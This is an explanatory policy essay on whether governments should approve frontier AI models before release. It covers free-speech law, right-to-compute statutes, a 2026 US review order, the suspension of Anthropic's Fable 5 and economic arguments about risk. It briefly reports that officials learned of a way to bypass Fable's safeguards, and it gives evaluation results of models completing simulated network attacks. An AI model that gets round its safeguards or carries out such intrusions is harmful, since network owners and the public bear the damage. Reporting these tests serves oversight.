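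The bill covers activities that involve speech to different degrees. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, even inside their own company. Paying for a data centre is not speech in any ordinary sense, but publishing a paper about a better way to train models plainly is. If prosecutors treated such a paper as part of "developing" a banned system, the free-speech objection would be very strong. Publishing weights falls somewhere in between, for the reasons in *Corley*.

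Running a model for customers is harder to classify. The company's computers take a question, perform a calculation and send back text. A computer has no free-speech rights, but the person reading the answer does. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that restrictions on AI can raise serious constitutional problems when they affect human speakers, readers or listeners. He thinks much depends on whether a rule targets a viewpoint, targets a subject or ignores content.

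In *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold takes a stronger position. He argues that most current proposals restrict content and would fail strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on AI-provided expert advice, which are very different from a rule about hacking. Peter Salib, a law professor, instead places AI outputs in less protected categories of speech, which would leave lawmakers significant but not limitless room to write safety rules.

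Courts have barely begun to choose between these views. A mother whose teenage son died by suicide after using Character.ai, a chatbot platform, sued the company that runs it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds, and the parties later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). As a result, no appeals court ruled on the case.

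The Supreme Court's January 2025 decision on TikTok may be a better guide. Congress had required the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or have it barred from the United States, where it had about 170 million users. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but unanimously upheld it. Congress's concern about a foreign government collecting Americans' data was unrelated to what the videos said, so the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. That test requires a law to serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

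By that reasoning, running an AI service probably does involve speech, but a law could still stop a company from offering a model that breaks into computers. The objection is even weaker for AI agents. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network and shuts it down issues its commands as text, but the law punishes the break-in regardless of how the commands are worded. A rule against models that say particular things about politics or medicine would face a much harder legal test.

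The Sanders-Casar bill's breadth is a bigger problem than the idea of regulating an AI service. Reason points out that the bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the first trait listed is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say existing models have. A pause on all advanced AI would also block many harmless answers, and a court might well find that this burdens more speech than necessary. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a researcher could risk prison without knowing exactly what the law prohibits. This vagueness objection doesn't depend on AI output being speech, since American courts can strike down any criminal law that is too vague to follow.

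If courts fully accepted the free-speech argument, they could threaten the mild measures that many opponents of prior approval offer as the alternative, such as transparency requirements and labels on synthetic content. Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* recounts one scholar's warning that treating language models as protected speakers would force courts to apply strict scrutiny to ordinary regulation, including these measures.

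### The right to compute

Some state legislators want to protect builders more directly, by creating a right to use computers. Montana passed the first such law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe the rights to property and free expression. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, and the law expressly counts a permit or a test as a government action.

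This is essentially strict scrutiny, and *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), from the technology industry association NetChoice, uses that term for a bill with the same wording. The change is large, because courts usually require only a rational reason for an economic regulation. The law puts the burden of proof on the state, as Thierer recommends, and makes that burden heavy. It defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" that the state cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its open-ended list of examples includes fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. Montana could probably still forbid the publication of a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, but it would have much more trouble defending a permit requirement for every powerful model.

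The law also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, in certain important decisions, to write a risk management policy after deploying the system. *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, says Montana's law requires a shutdown mechanism, but the enacted text contains no such requirement.

In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault give the example of a family who must get special approval to run a home server. Both work for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for right-to-compute laws. They say that SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, moved in that direction, but concede that its thresholds were meant for the largest developers. A family's server would fall far below the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs. They mainly worry that a legislature could lower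 the threshold later, which is a reasonable concern as computing gets cheaper. A law could address it by requiring a new vote for any reduction.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, offers a text with the same test in ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*. Its spread has been slow:

| State | What happened to the proposal |
|---|---|
| Montana | Became law in April 2025 |
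| Ohio | Still in a House committee in March 2026 |
| South Carolina | Introduced in January 2026 and sent to committee |
| New Hampshire | Bill sent for further study by June 2026; an earlier constitutional amendment failed in the House |
| Idaho | Failed in committee |

The New Hampshire outcome comes from Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), the Ohio status from the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, and the Idaho result from Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Gizmodo also reports that critics think the laws would mainly help large corporations by limiting what states and towns can do about AI projects.

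Montana's law offers little protection against the proposals now before Congress. It binds only state and local government and expressly does not preempt federal law. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later Montana legislature could pass a licensing law that overrides it. New Hampshire's failed amendment would have put the right in the state constitution, where a simple majority could not repeal it, but a federal approval requirement would have overridden that too.

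## Legitimacy: who may decide, and the American review of frontier models

Montana's right-to-compute law and the approval bills in Congress have opposite aims, but under either one elected legislators would decide when a developer needs permission. In 2026, without a legislative vote, the federal government began to influence which frontier models reached the public. Critics on the left and the right questioned the government's legitimacy, meaning its right to decide at all. A company can agree that its model is risky and still dispute a particular official's authority to block it.

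### Two claims to the decision

Supporters of prior approval argue that the people an engineered epidemic would kill can't each bargain with the laboratory, so someone has to decide on their behalf. They think this should be the government, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Transformer's June newsletter article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* starts from the same idea that private companies should not choose the risks society bears.

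The claim has two gaps. An elected legislature may pass the law, but appointed staff whom few voters could name apply it to each model. An American government also answers only to Americans, while an epidemic would spread to other countries.

Defenders of permissionless innovation answer that an official who can hold up a product worth billions can reward friends and punish critics, so it is safest if nobody has that power. In their view, users should decide which products succeed, and courts should deal with the harms, because there both sides present evidence to a judge who doesn't depend on the company or the official. When reports spread in May that the White House might vet new models, Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute called such authority "ripe for abuse no matter the administration".

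This claim has gaps too. A user's choice counts as consent only to the risks that user bears, and a court usually cannot act until someone has been harmed.

### From Mythos to an executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos and decided against a general release because of the model's hacking abilities. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could find flaws before attackers did. At that point a private company alone was choosing who could use one of the most capable hacking tools in existence.

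Anthropic then wanted to admit more companies to the programme, and the White House refused. Anthropic complied, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had any legal say in this. The European Union had been pressing for its own key firms to get access, and Mowshowitz could not tell whether White House officials were worried about security or just annoyed with the Europeans. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thought the refusal did little harm in itself but set a bad precedent.

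Officials were meanwhile considering a formal process. In May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the federal evaluation centre, test their unreleased models, as Hadas Gold reported for CNN. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, and the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. According to Mowshowitz, these tests had never carried consequences and had not noticeably slowed releases. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested going further and vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

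President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May (the date given in Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing*, 2026). He withdrew it hours before the ceremony because he feared it would slow American companies in the race with China. The draft allowed 90 days for a government review, and the version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut this to 30. Both versions made the review voluntary, but the June order added a statement that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security reads that statement as a rejection of Hassett's idea.

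### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the White House order covers frontier models and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process.

Section 3(a) tells them to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials. They share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how close its model came to the threshold. The test covers only hacking, so a model that gave expert help with a biological virus but posed no threat to computers would not qualify.

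Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies and, if it does, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

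The 30 days in the second provision come before the partners get the model, though news reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order doesn't specify how long the partners would have the model before the general public. A developer that followed the order exactly could therefore wait much longer than 30 days between giving the government a model and selling it to everyone.

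Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Because the clause is limited to that section, it leaves untouched any power officials have under other laws. Under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that felt pressure to treat the voluntary framework as compulsory could not sue under section 3(c).

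An author at Just Security argued that the disclaimer changed little, because the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and courts would have blocked an attempt. The site's other article on the order was critical of the disclaimer. It argued that a test of hacking ability is the most practical basis for a mandatory rule, since a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't. It also argued that a voluntary scheme can't bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind.

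The Congressional Research Service noted that the order doesn't itself define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems an attractive target for hackers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the signing, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was meant to give the public Mythos's abilities, with safeguards. The company says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had tested those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Transformer, citing an official who spoke to Axios, wrote that Anthropic went ahead although officials had tried to persuade it to hold the launch.

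Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls normally stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreigners. Anthropic cut off access to both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality that evening. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter.

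The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said that the demonstration it saw had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no company could launch anything if one narrow weakness were grounds for a recall, because nobody can yet make safeguards perfect. The warning had come from Amazon and other companies, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

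The government never set out its side in comparable detail. The official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger, possibly within a few weeks. That was an odd condition, because no improvement to Fable could have met it. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the ban, he gave a different reason in his letter, that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". An outsider can't tell from these statements what the company had done wrong or what it had fixed.

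A few days before the end of June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

OpenAI introduced its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. The article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, treats that report as the moment when government approval of releases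 became established practice.

OpenAI had agreed to a request rather than obeyed an order, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that declined a request. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what would get approved, according to PYMNTS.

The framework required by the June order might have replaced informal judgment with rules. On 3 August a White House official said that it had been ready by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with AI companies in private, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order doesn't require the framework to be published.

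The public knows of the framework's contents through people briefed at those meetings. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they said that it applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". Companies were to submit models nearly ready for launch. During the 30 days, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and a mix of officials, rather than a single office, would review it.

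Employees would also have limited access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework covers some internal use of a model, which most proposals for governing releases leave out.

The reported exclusion of open models is harder to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release would be most useful for the models the framework leaves out. Officials may have reasoned that they have no power over the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models, but that wouldn't explain exempting American open models.

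The framework was still secret two months later. On 6 October, Ashley Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that Democrats were demanding it. A week later, Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has seen it and how it affects sharing models with foreign governments.

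### Did this amount to licensing?

The events of 2026 only partly fit the label of de facto licensing. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June after officials had asked it to wait, so it didn't need their consent then, but three days later it did. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the government's timetable, although it had no legal duty to limit the model. Companies with open or less advanced models seem to have faced no such control. If this was a licensing system, it covered a few leading laboratories and began in earnest with the June letter.

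Writers who disagree on most other questions disliked the result. Thierer and Chilson, who had long opposed Anthropic's calls for regulation, called the directive "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" in a joint post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). They predicted that companies would hold back new models for fear of an order they could not foresee. After the August meetings, Thierer told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything from the Biden years.

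Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional in late June, accepted the government's security concerns as serious but objected to its method. He complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are", including the officials themselves. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. Senior officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his appointment, and the centre's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis.

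According to Ball, delay is also expensive for the developer, because a laboratory earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He feared that democracy would suffer too if only the government and a hundred or so chosen companies could use the best models.

Ball wrongly predicted that officials would keep answering "no" until they had a safety standard. They released Fable 5 and cleared GPT-5.6 within about two weeks of his essay, before the framework existed. The approvals were good news for the companies, but they make the legitimacy problem worse. Officials have as much discretion when they approve models without a standard as when they refuse them, and an approved company has little reason to ask how they decided.

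Transformer was the most sympathetic to licensing in principle. It said dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the June version arbitrary and criticized it for coming after customers had started using the model. The government had also used export law for a purpose Congress never gave it. And because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, nobody could be sure whether safety was the real motive.

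The Center for American Progress stressed that last point most. It conceded that another administration might have acted in the same way against Mythos, but it worried about a president choosing in secret which companies are "trusted partners". It suggested that he could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold up one company's model while letting a rival in which his family had invested go ahead. The article offers no evidence that either has happened, but because the rules are unpublished, nobody outside would find out if one did.

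### Approval itself, or approval without law?

The episode is awkward for both sides. Opponents of prior approval can point to the delay, the secrecy and the suspicion of a grudge as the problems they warned about. Supporters can reply that nobody had proposed requiring approval through a letter sent without warning. Congress could address some of the complaints in a statute, but no statute would resolve the others.

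| Complaint about the 2026 reviews | Would a well-drafted statute remove it? |
|---|---|
| No law gave officials a general power over releases | Yes |
| The order came after customers had begun using the model | Yes, if officials had to decide before launch |
| Developers could not find out the criteria | Only for abilities that officials know how to test |
| The company had no practical appeal | Yes on paper, though perhaps too slowly to help |
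| A political dispute may have influenced the decision | Partly |
| The public went without a useful model | No |

Officials can publish the criteria for review even when the tests have to stay secret. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests combining classified attack tests with a public threshold, based on computing power or ability, that tells developers whether they face a review. It also proposes judging the rules by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can say what makes a model covered. In the autumn of 2026 most of them could not. For dangers that are harder to test than hacking, though, a statute can't oblige officials to publish a standard they don't have.

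A right of appeal is hard to make useful because courts are slow. The main export-control statute, from 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual court review of federal agencies. A new law could easily allow more review, but an ordinary lawsuit takes months or years, and Anthropic lost its model for 19 days. Bernstein's case over his encryption program lasted four years before an appeals court first ruled on it. If Ball is right that a model earns much of its money in its first few months, a company needs to get before a judge within days. Otherwise, a lawsuit would do little more than establish afterwards that the government had been wrong.

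Political influence would also persist to some extent under a statute. The president who quarrelled with Anthropic would nominate the head of any approval agency, and the dismissal at CAISI suggests that an expert might not last long in the job. Written reasons and a published record would make it easier to detect a decision driven by a grudge, but would not rule one out. Defenders of permissionless innovation are right to count this risk against approval in general.

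They can also fairly reply that lawful approval could easily be slower than the arbitrary kind, and that it would apply to everyone for as long as the statute lasted. The improvised controls lasted 19 days for Fable, and OpenAI got the go-ahead 12 days after the limited launch of GPT-5.6. One Senate bill would impose a 45-day review on every covered model.

However, the episode weakens the assumption that a country without an approval law will have no approval. The United States had no licensing statute, its president was hostile to regulation, and his order disclaimed any permit requirement, yet the government took a model off the market ten days after he signed the order. Mowshowitz blamed a lack of preparation, arguing that governments that refuse to write rules beforehand improvise worse ones in a crisis. Ball similarly thought that the models' abilities, rather than anyone's rhetoric,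 had forced the government to act. He compared AI companies with cryptocurrency firms, which came to prefer clear rules to unpredictable enforcement after their battles with the Biden administration.

Chilson came close to conceding the point in the spring, when he argued that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than a formal regulatory system because they favour people with connections. If officials are going to intervene in an emergency anyway, this is a reason to give them a narrow legal power with conditions attached, but it doesn't show that they should approve every model in advance. The Center for American Progress similarly proposes that Congress give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic, the affected company, says that the government should be able to block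 unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The episode involved only two models and one unusually combative administration, so it is weak evidence of how a competent agency would perform. It is better evidence of what happens when a government wants to stop a model but has no law designed for the purpose, and in that respect it supports writing one.

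### Who shapes the rules

A statute would not settle who writes the details. Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its regulator for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually ends this way, because a few firms with a lot at stake will lobby harder than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. On his theory, firms have especially strong reason to capture an approval system, since a veto over new products can keep competitors out.

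The way the framework was drafted gives this worry some support. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published. Companies that have read the rules can design their tests around them, while those that haven't may not even apply. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described that fear within the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants binding rules, objected on behalf of the public that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work".

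Small and open laboratories disagree about whether excluding open models from the review will help or hurt them. Exclusion spares them the delay, which helps them catch up with the leaders. But customers may come to treat a reviewed model as "government-approved" and avoid the rest. Some companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

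It is also unclear who captured whom. The exemption for open models suits Nvidia, which sells chips they run on. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models. He met Trump and Lutnick the week before the August briefing, which Nvidia staff attended. These contacts suggest that he may have influenced the exemption, but no report shows that he asked for it. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best access to officials, yet they were the only firms to face delays. Their treatment looks less like capture than like officials using informal power over companies that could not easily refuse.

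Amazon's role in June shows another way secrecy can distort the process. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also builds its own models, so it had reasons both to protect Fable and to compete with it. Its warning may have been responsible, but the government acted on it without publishing the evidence. A less scrupulous competitor could use the same channel to take a rival's product off the market.

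Leaving release decisions to the companies doesn't eliminate capture, because an industry can also lobby for the absence of rules. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding in 2025 and supported candidates from both parties in the midterm elections. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, described the industry's message to politicians as a request to regulate it, but "don't really" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Defenders of permissionless innovation can reply that an agency with a veto gives lobbyists a specific decision to influence.

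Representative Lori Trahan argued in August that AI oversight should move from the security services to a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Openness would help limit capture because rivals, journalists and members of Congress could spot a rule written for one company. It would help less with the problem Stigler identified, since the large firms would still send the most lawyers.

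### What voters wanted

Supporters of public control say they act for the people who bear the risk, so it matters what those people want. The midterm elections of 3 November gave some evidence. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Lau and colleagues concluded that voters appeared to have given Congress a mandate to address AI policy, but that its shape was unclear. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% called the two subjects a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

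Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, told a Newsweek event that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. This figure and the previous survey's can both be right because the questions differ. A voter can call five things major factors and still name the cost of living when asked which one decided their vote. CBS News (2026) found that the election was mostly about the economy and the president. But Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Demand for tougher rules seems to be broad, but not urgent for most people.

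The polls joined AI to data centres, which seriously limits what they can prove. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built in their community. Opinions about data centres and AI are connected, since most voters thought AI does more harm than good and those voters were the ones who opposed data centres. But people also object to data centres because of electricity bills, water and noise, and would do so even if every model inside were perfectly safe. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants who heard that data centres keep satellite navigation and Netflix running replied that both already worked fine.

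Local ballots show the same mixture. Mills reported that the side opposed to data centre development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them, so Crowell & Moring overstate the result when they describe it as voters passing more than 40 restrictions. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic candidates, warned against reading a national mandate into the results, because some places want the investment.

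None of the reported answers shows whether voters want a federal agency to approve models before release. Someone who told a pollster that AI companies need a crackdown might have meant licensing, higher taxes, lawsuits or protection for jobs. The results give Congress a good reason to legislate on AI but little guidance on which default to choose. They also came five months after the Commerce Department's letter, so they can't supply the consent it lacked. The president could cite his 2024 election as consent, but he had campaigned on repealing the Biden administration's AI order for hindering innovation.

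The local votes had one democratic advantage over any federal review, because most of the people who would live beside a data centre and put up with its noise and water use could vote on it. No electorate includes everyone a dangerous model could harm. The foreign users of Fable 5 had no vote in the US government when the Commerce Department cut them off, and they would have had none if it had let a dangerous model through.

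## Knowledge: what can be known before release

A government with an undisputed right to approve AI models would still have to know which ones to refuse. Opponents of prior approval doubt that anyone can know this before release. Their argument began in the 1940s as one about economic planning.

### Hayek and the man on the spot

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, observed that an economy depends largely on knowledge that is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge that a vessel is about to sail half empty. Nobody can send such facts to a planning board in time, and the statistics that do reach the board leave them out. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing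 why.

An agency that weighed a general-purpose model's benefits against its risks would have the same problem as the planning board. The benefits depend on what pharmacists, translators and bridge inspectors would do with the model, and they don't know that until they have tried it. Ball similarly argues in Hyperdimensional that people discover what a general-purpose technology is for by using it.

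Officials are less ignorant about a model's dangers than about its uses. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best available scientific knowledge, although he thought choosing the experts was a problem in itself. Whether a model can break into a hospital's network is much closer to a scientific question than whether a pharmacist will find it useful. Prices are also a poor guide to danger. The price of tin reflects how much people want it, but the price of a model doesn't reflect the risk to strangers unless a court or an insurer makes the developer pay for it. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted bans on poisonous substances as compatible with a competitive economy.

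His argument is therefore stronger against an agency that judges whether a model is worth having, as the FDA does with drugs, than against one that only tests for a few named dangers. Even the knowledge needed for those tests is partly dispersed, as Amazon's part in the warning about Fable 5 suggests.

### Wildavsky on trial without error

Wildavsky (1979) applied a similar argument to safety in *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He reasoned that if people may not do anything until they know how it will turn out, they can't do anything new. Early versions of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because engineers learn from the failures, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. He thought the steam engine would never have passed a test that demanded proof of safety first.

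Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which tries to stop dangers before they appear, with resilience. He thought a society needs some of each, but feared that too much anticipation would itself be dangerous. Guarding against every conceivable risk raises costs, which drives out small producers and leaves everyone dependent on a few large organisations, whose mistakes are big ones.

In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, as Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. If either kind of knowledge is missing, a precaution may do more harm than good and use up resources that people will need when real trouble arrives.

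The American Enterprise Institute (2024) applied this argument to SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, criticizing it for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. The criticism would be fairer if applied to a detailed licensing law, because SB 1047 mostly required developers to write and follow their own safety plans.

### The errors people can learn from

Learning by trial and error works only with certain kinds of error, and Wildavsky identified some of the limits himself. He wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses". In his view, a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks, as when one restaurant closes and the others learn from its mistakes, but this works only if the parts don't all fail together. A popular AI model goes to millions of people at once, and every copy has the same flaws, so a trick that defeats the safeguards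 for one user will probably work for the rest. Giving a model to a few dozen trusted companies first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is much closer to a small dose.

People also have to survive an error to learn from it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a situation so precarious that the slightest mistake could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that case, they wrote, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". The 1979 letter likewise reserved anticipation for the most likely or most dangerous evils. Quoting Wildavsky against every precaution is therefore a mistake. But his test in *Searching for Safety* depends on how well people understand a danger, regardless of how large it is. The test would call for resilience against a poorly understood danger that could kill millions, which is the wrong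 answer if nobody would be left to recover.

Finally, somebody has to notice the error, work out its cause and tell others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can read the logs after an attack, but one that has published the weights may never learn that an attack took place. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Short complained that Wildavsky took for granted that a firm's short-term interests would fit with this kind of learning, an assumption that "has not often stood up to empirical inquiry". Short also credited many gains in public health to scientists and governments who went looking for hazards. A defender of trial and error therefore has good reason to support compulsory reporting of AI incidents, even though the rule applies to companies before any particular harm occurs.

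### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life but don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 governments could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee smog. By the time the smog was visible to everybody, whole cities depended on cars.

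Both sides of the AI dispute use the dilemma. Supporters of prior approval stress how hard it is to control a technology late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this difficulty to the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue. Opponents stress how little is known early. Thierer, writing for the Technology Liberation Front (2018), treats the dilemma as a version of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law, with early control quietly added as the solution. He complains that scholars who call for early control rarely say what it would consist of. He expects society to "muddle through", as it has before.

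Because mistakes are inevitable, Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply, rather than forecasting harms and controlling them early. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* stresses his debt to the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows through the correction of errors. Collingridge favoured small units, low fixed costs and several alternatives kept open. Wildavsky wanted much the same for energy, and said he would limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the industry. But Collingridge also thought that learning by trial and error requires the affected groups to share power, "each having a veto", which is much more control than Thierer would accept.

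By this standard, a frontier model is easy to correct while its developer controls access to it. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's letter, which no car maker could do with its cars. The industry behind such models is harder to correct because it depends on huge data centres that take years to build, and Collingridge saw long lead times and heavy capital costs as signs that a technology resists correction. Models with published weights are the hardest to correct, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

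Croy's main objection is that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge's advice would therefore be useless if ignorance were total, but Croy argues that it rarely is. People could predict the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than they could have predicted those of the petrol car in 1908. Similarly, people can better predict the effects of a new AI model when it closely resembles the last one.

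Laws can also become entrenched. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission began in 1962 to accept only applications based on "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate the world, although experts at the time didn't consider them the most promising design for either safety or efficiency. Engineers are only now returning to some of the alternatives. The European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, was more than 100 pages long and didn't mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Bryan and Teodoridis would restrict developers in advance only for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. Whether frontier AI poses harms of that kind depends on what tests can find.

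### What a hacking test can find

Evaluators measure hacking better than any other ability. According to Just Security, tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or encourages self-harm are much more contested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the clearest results on hacking. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

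AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reported on three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than half the cost of GPT-6 Astra's, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

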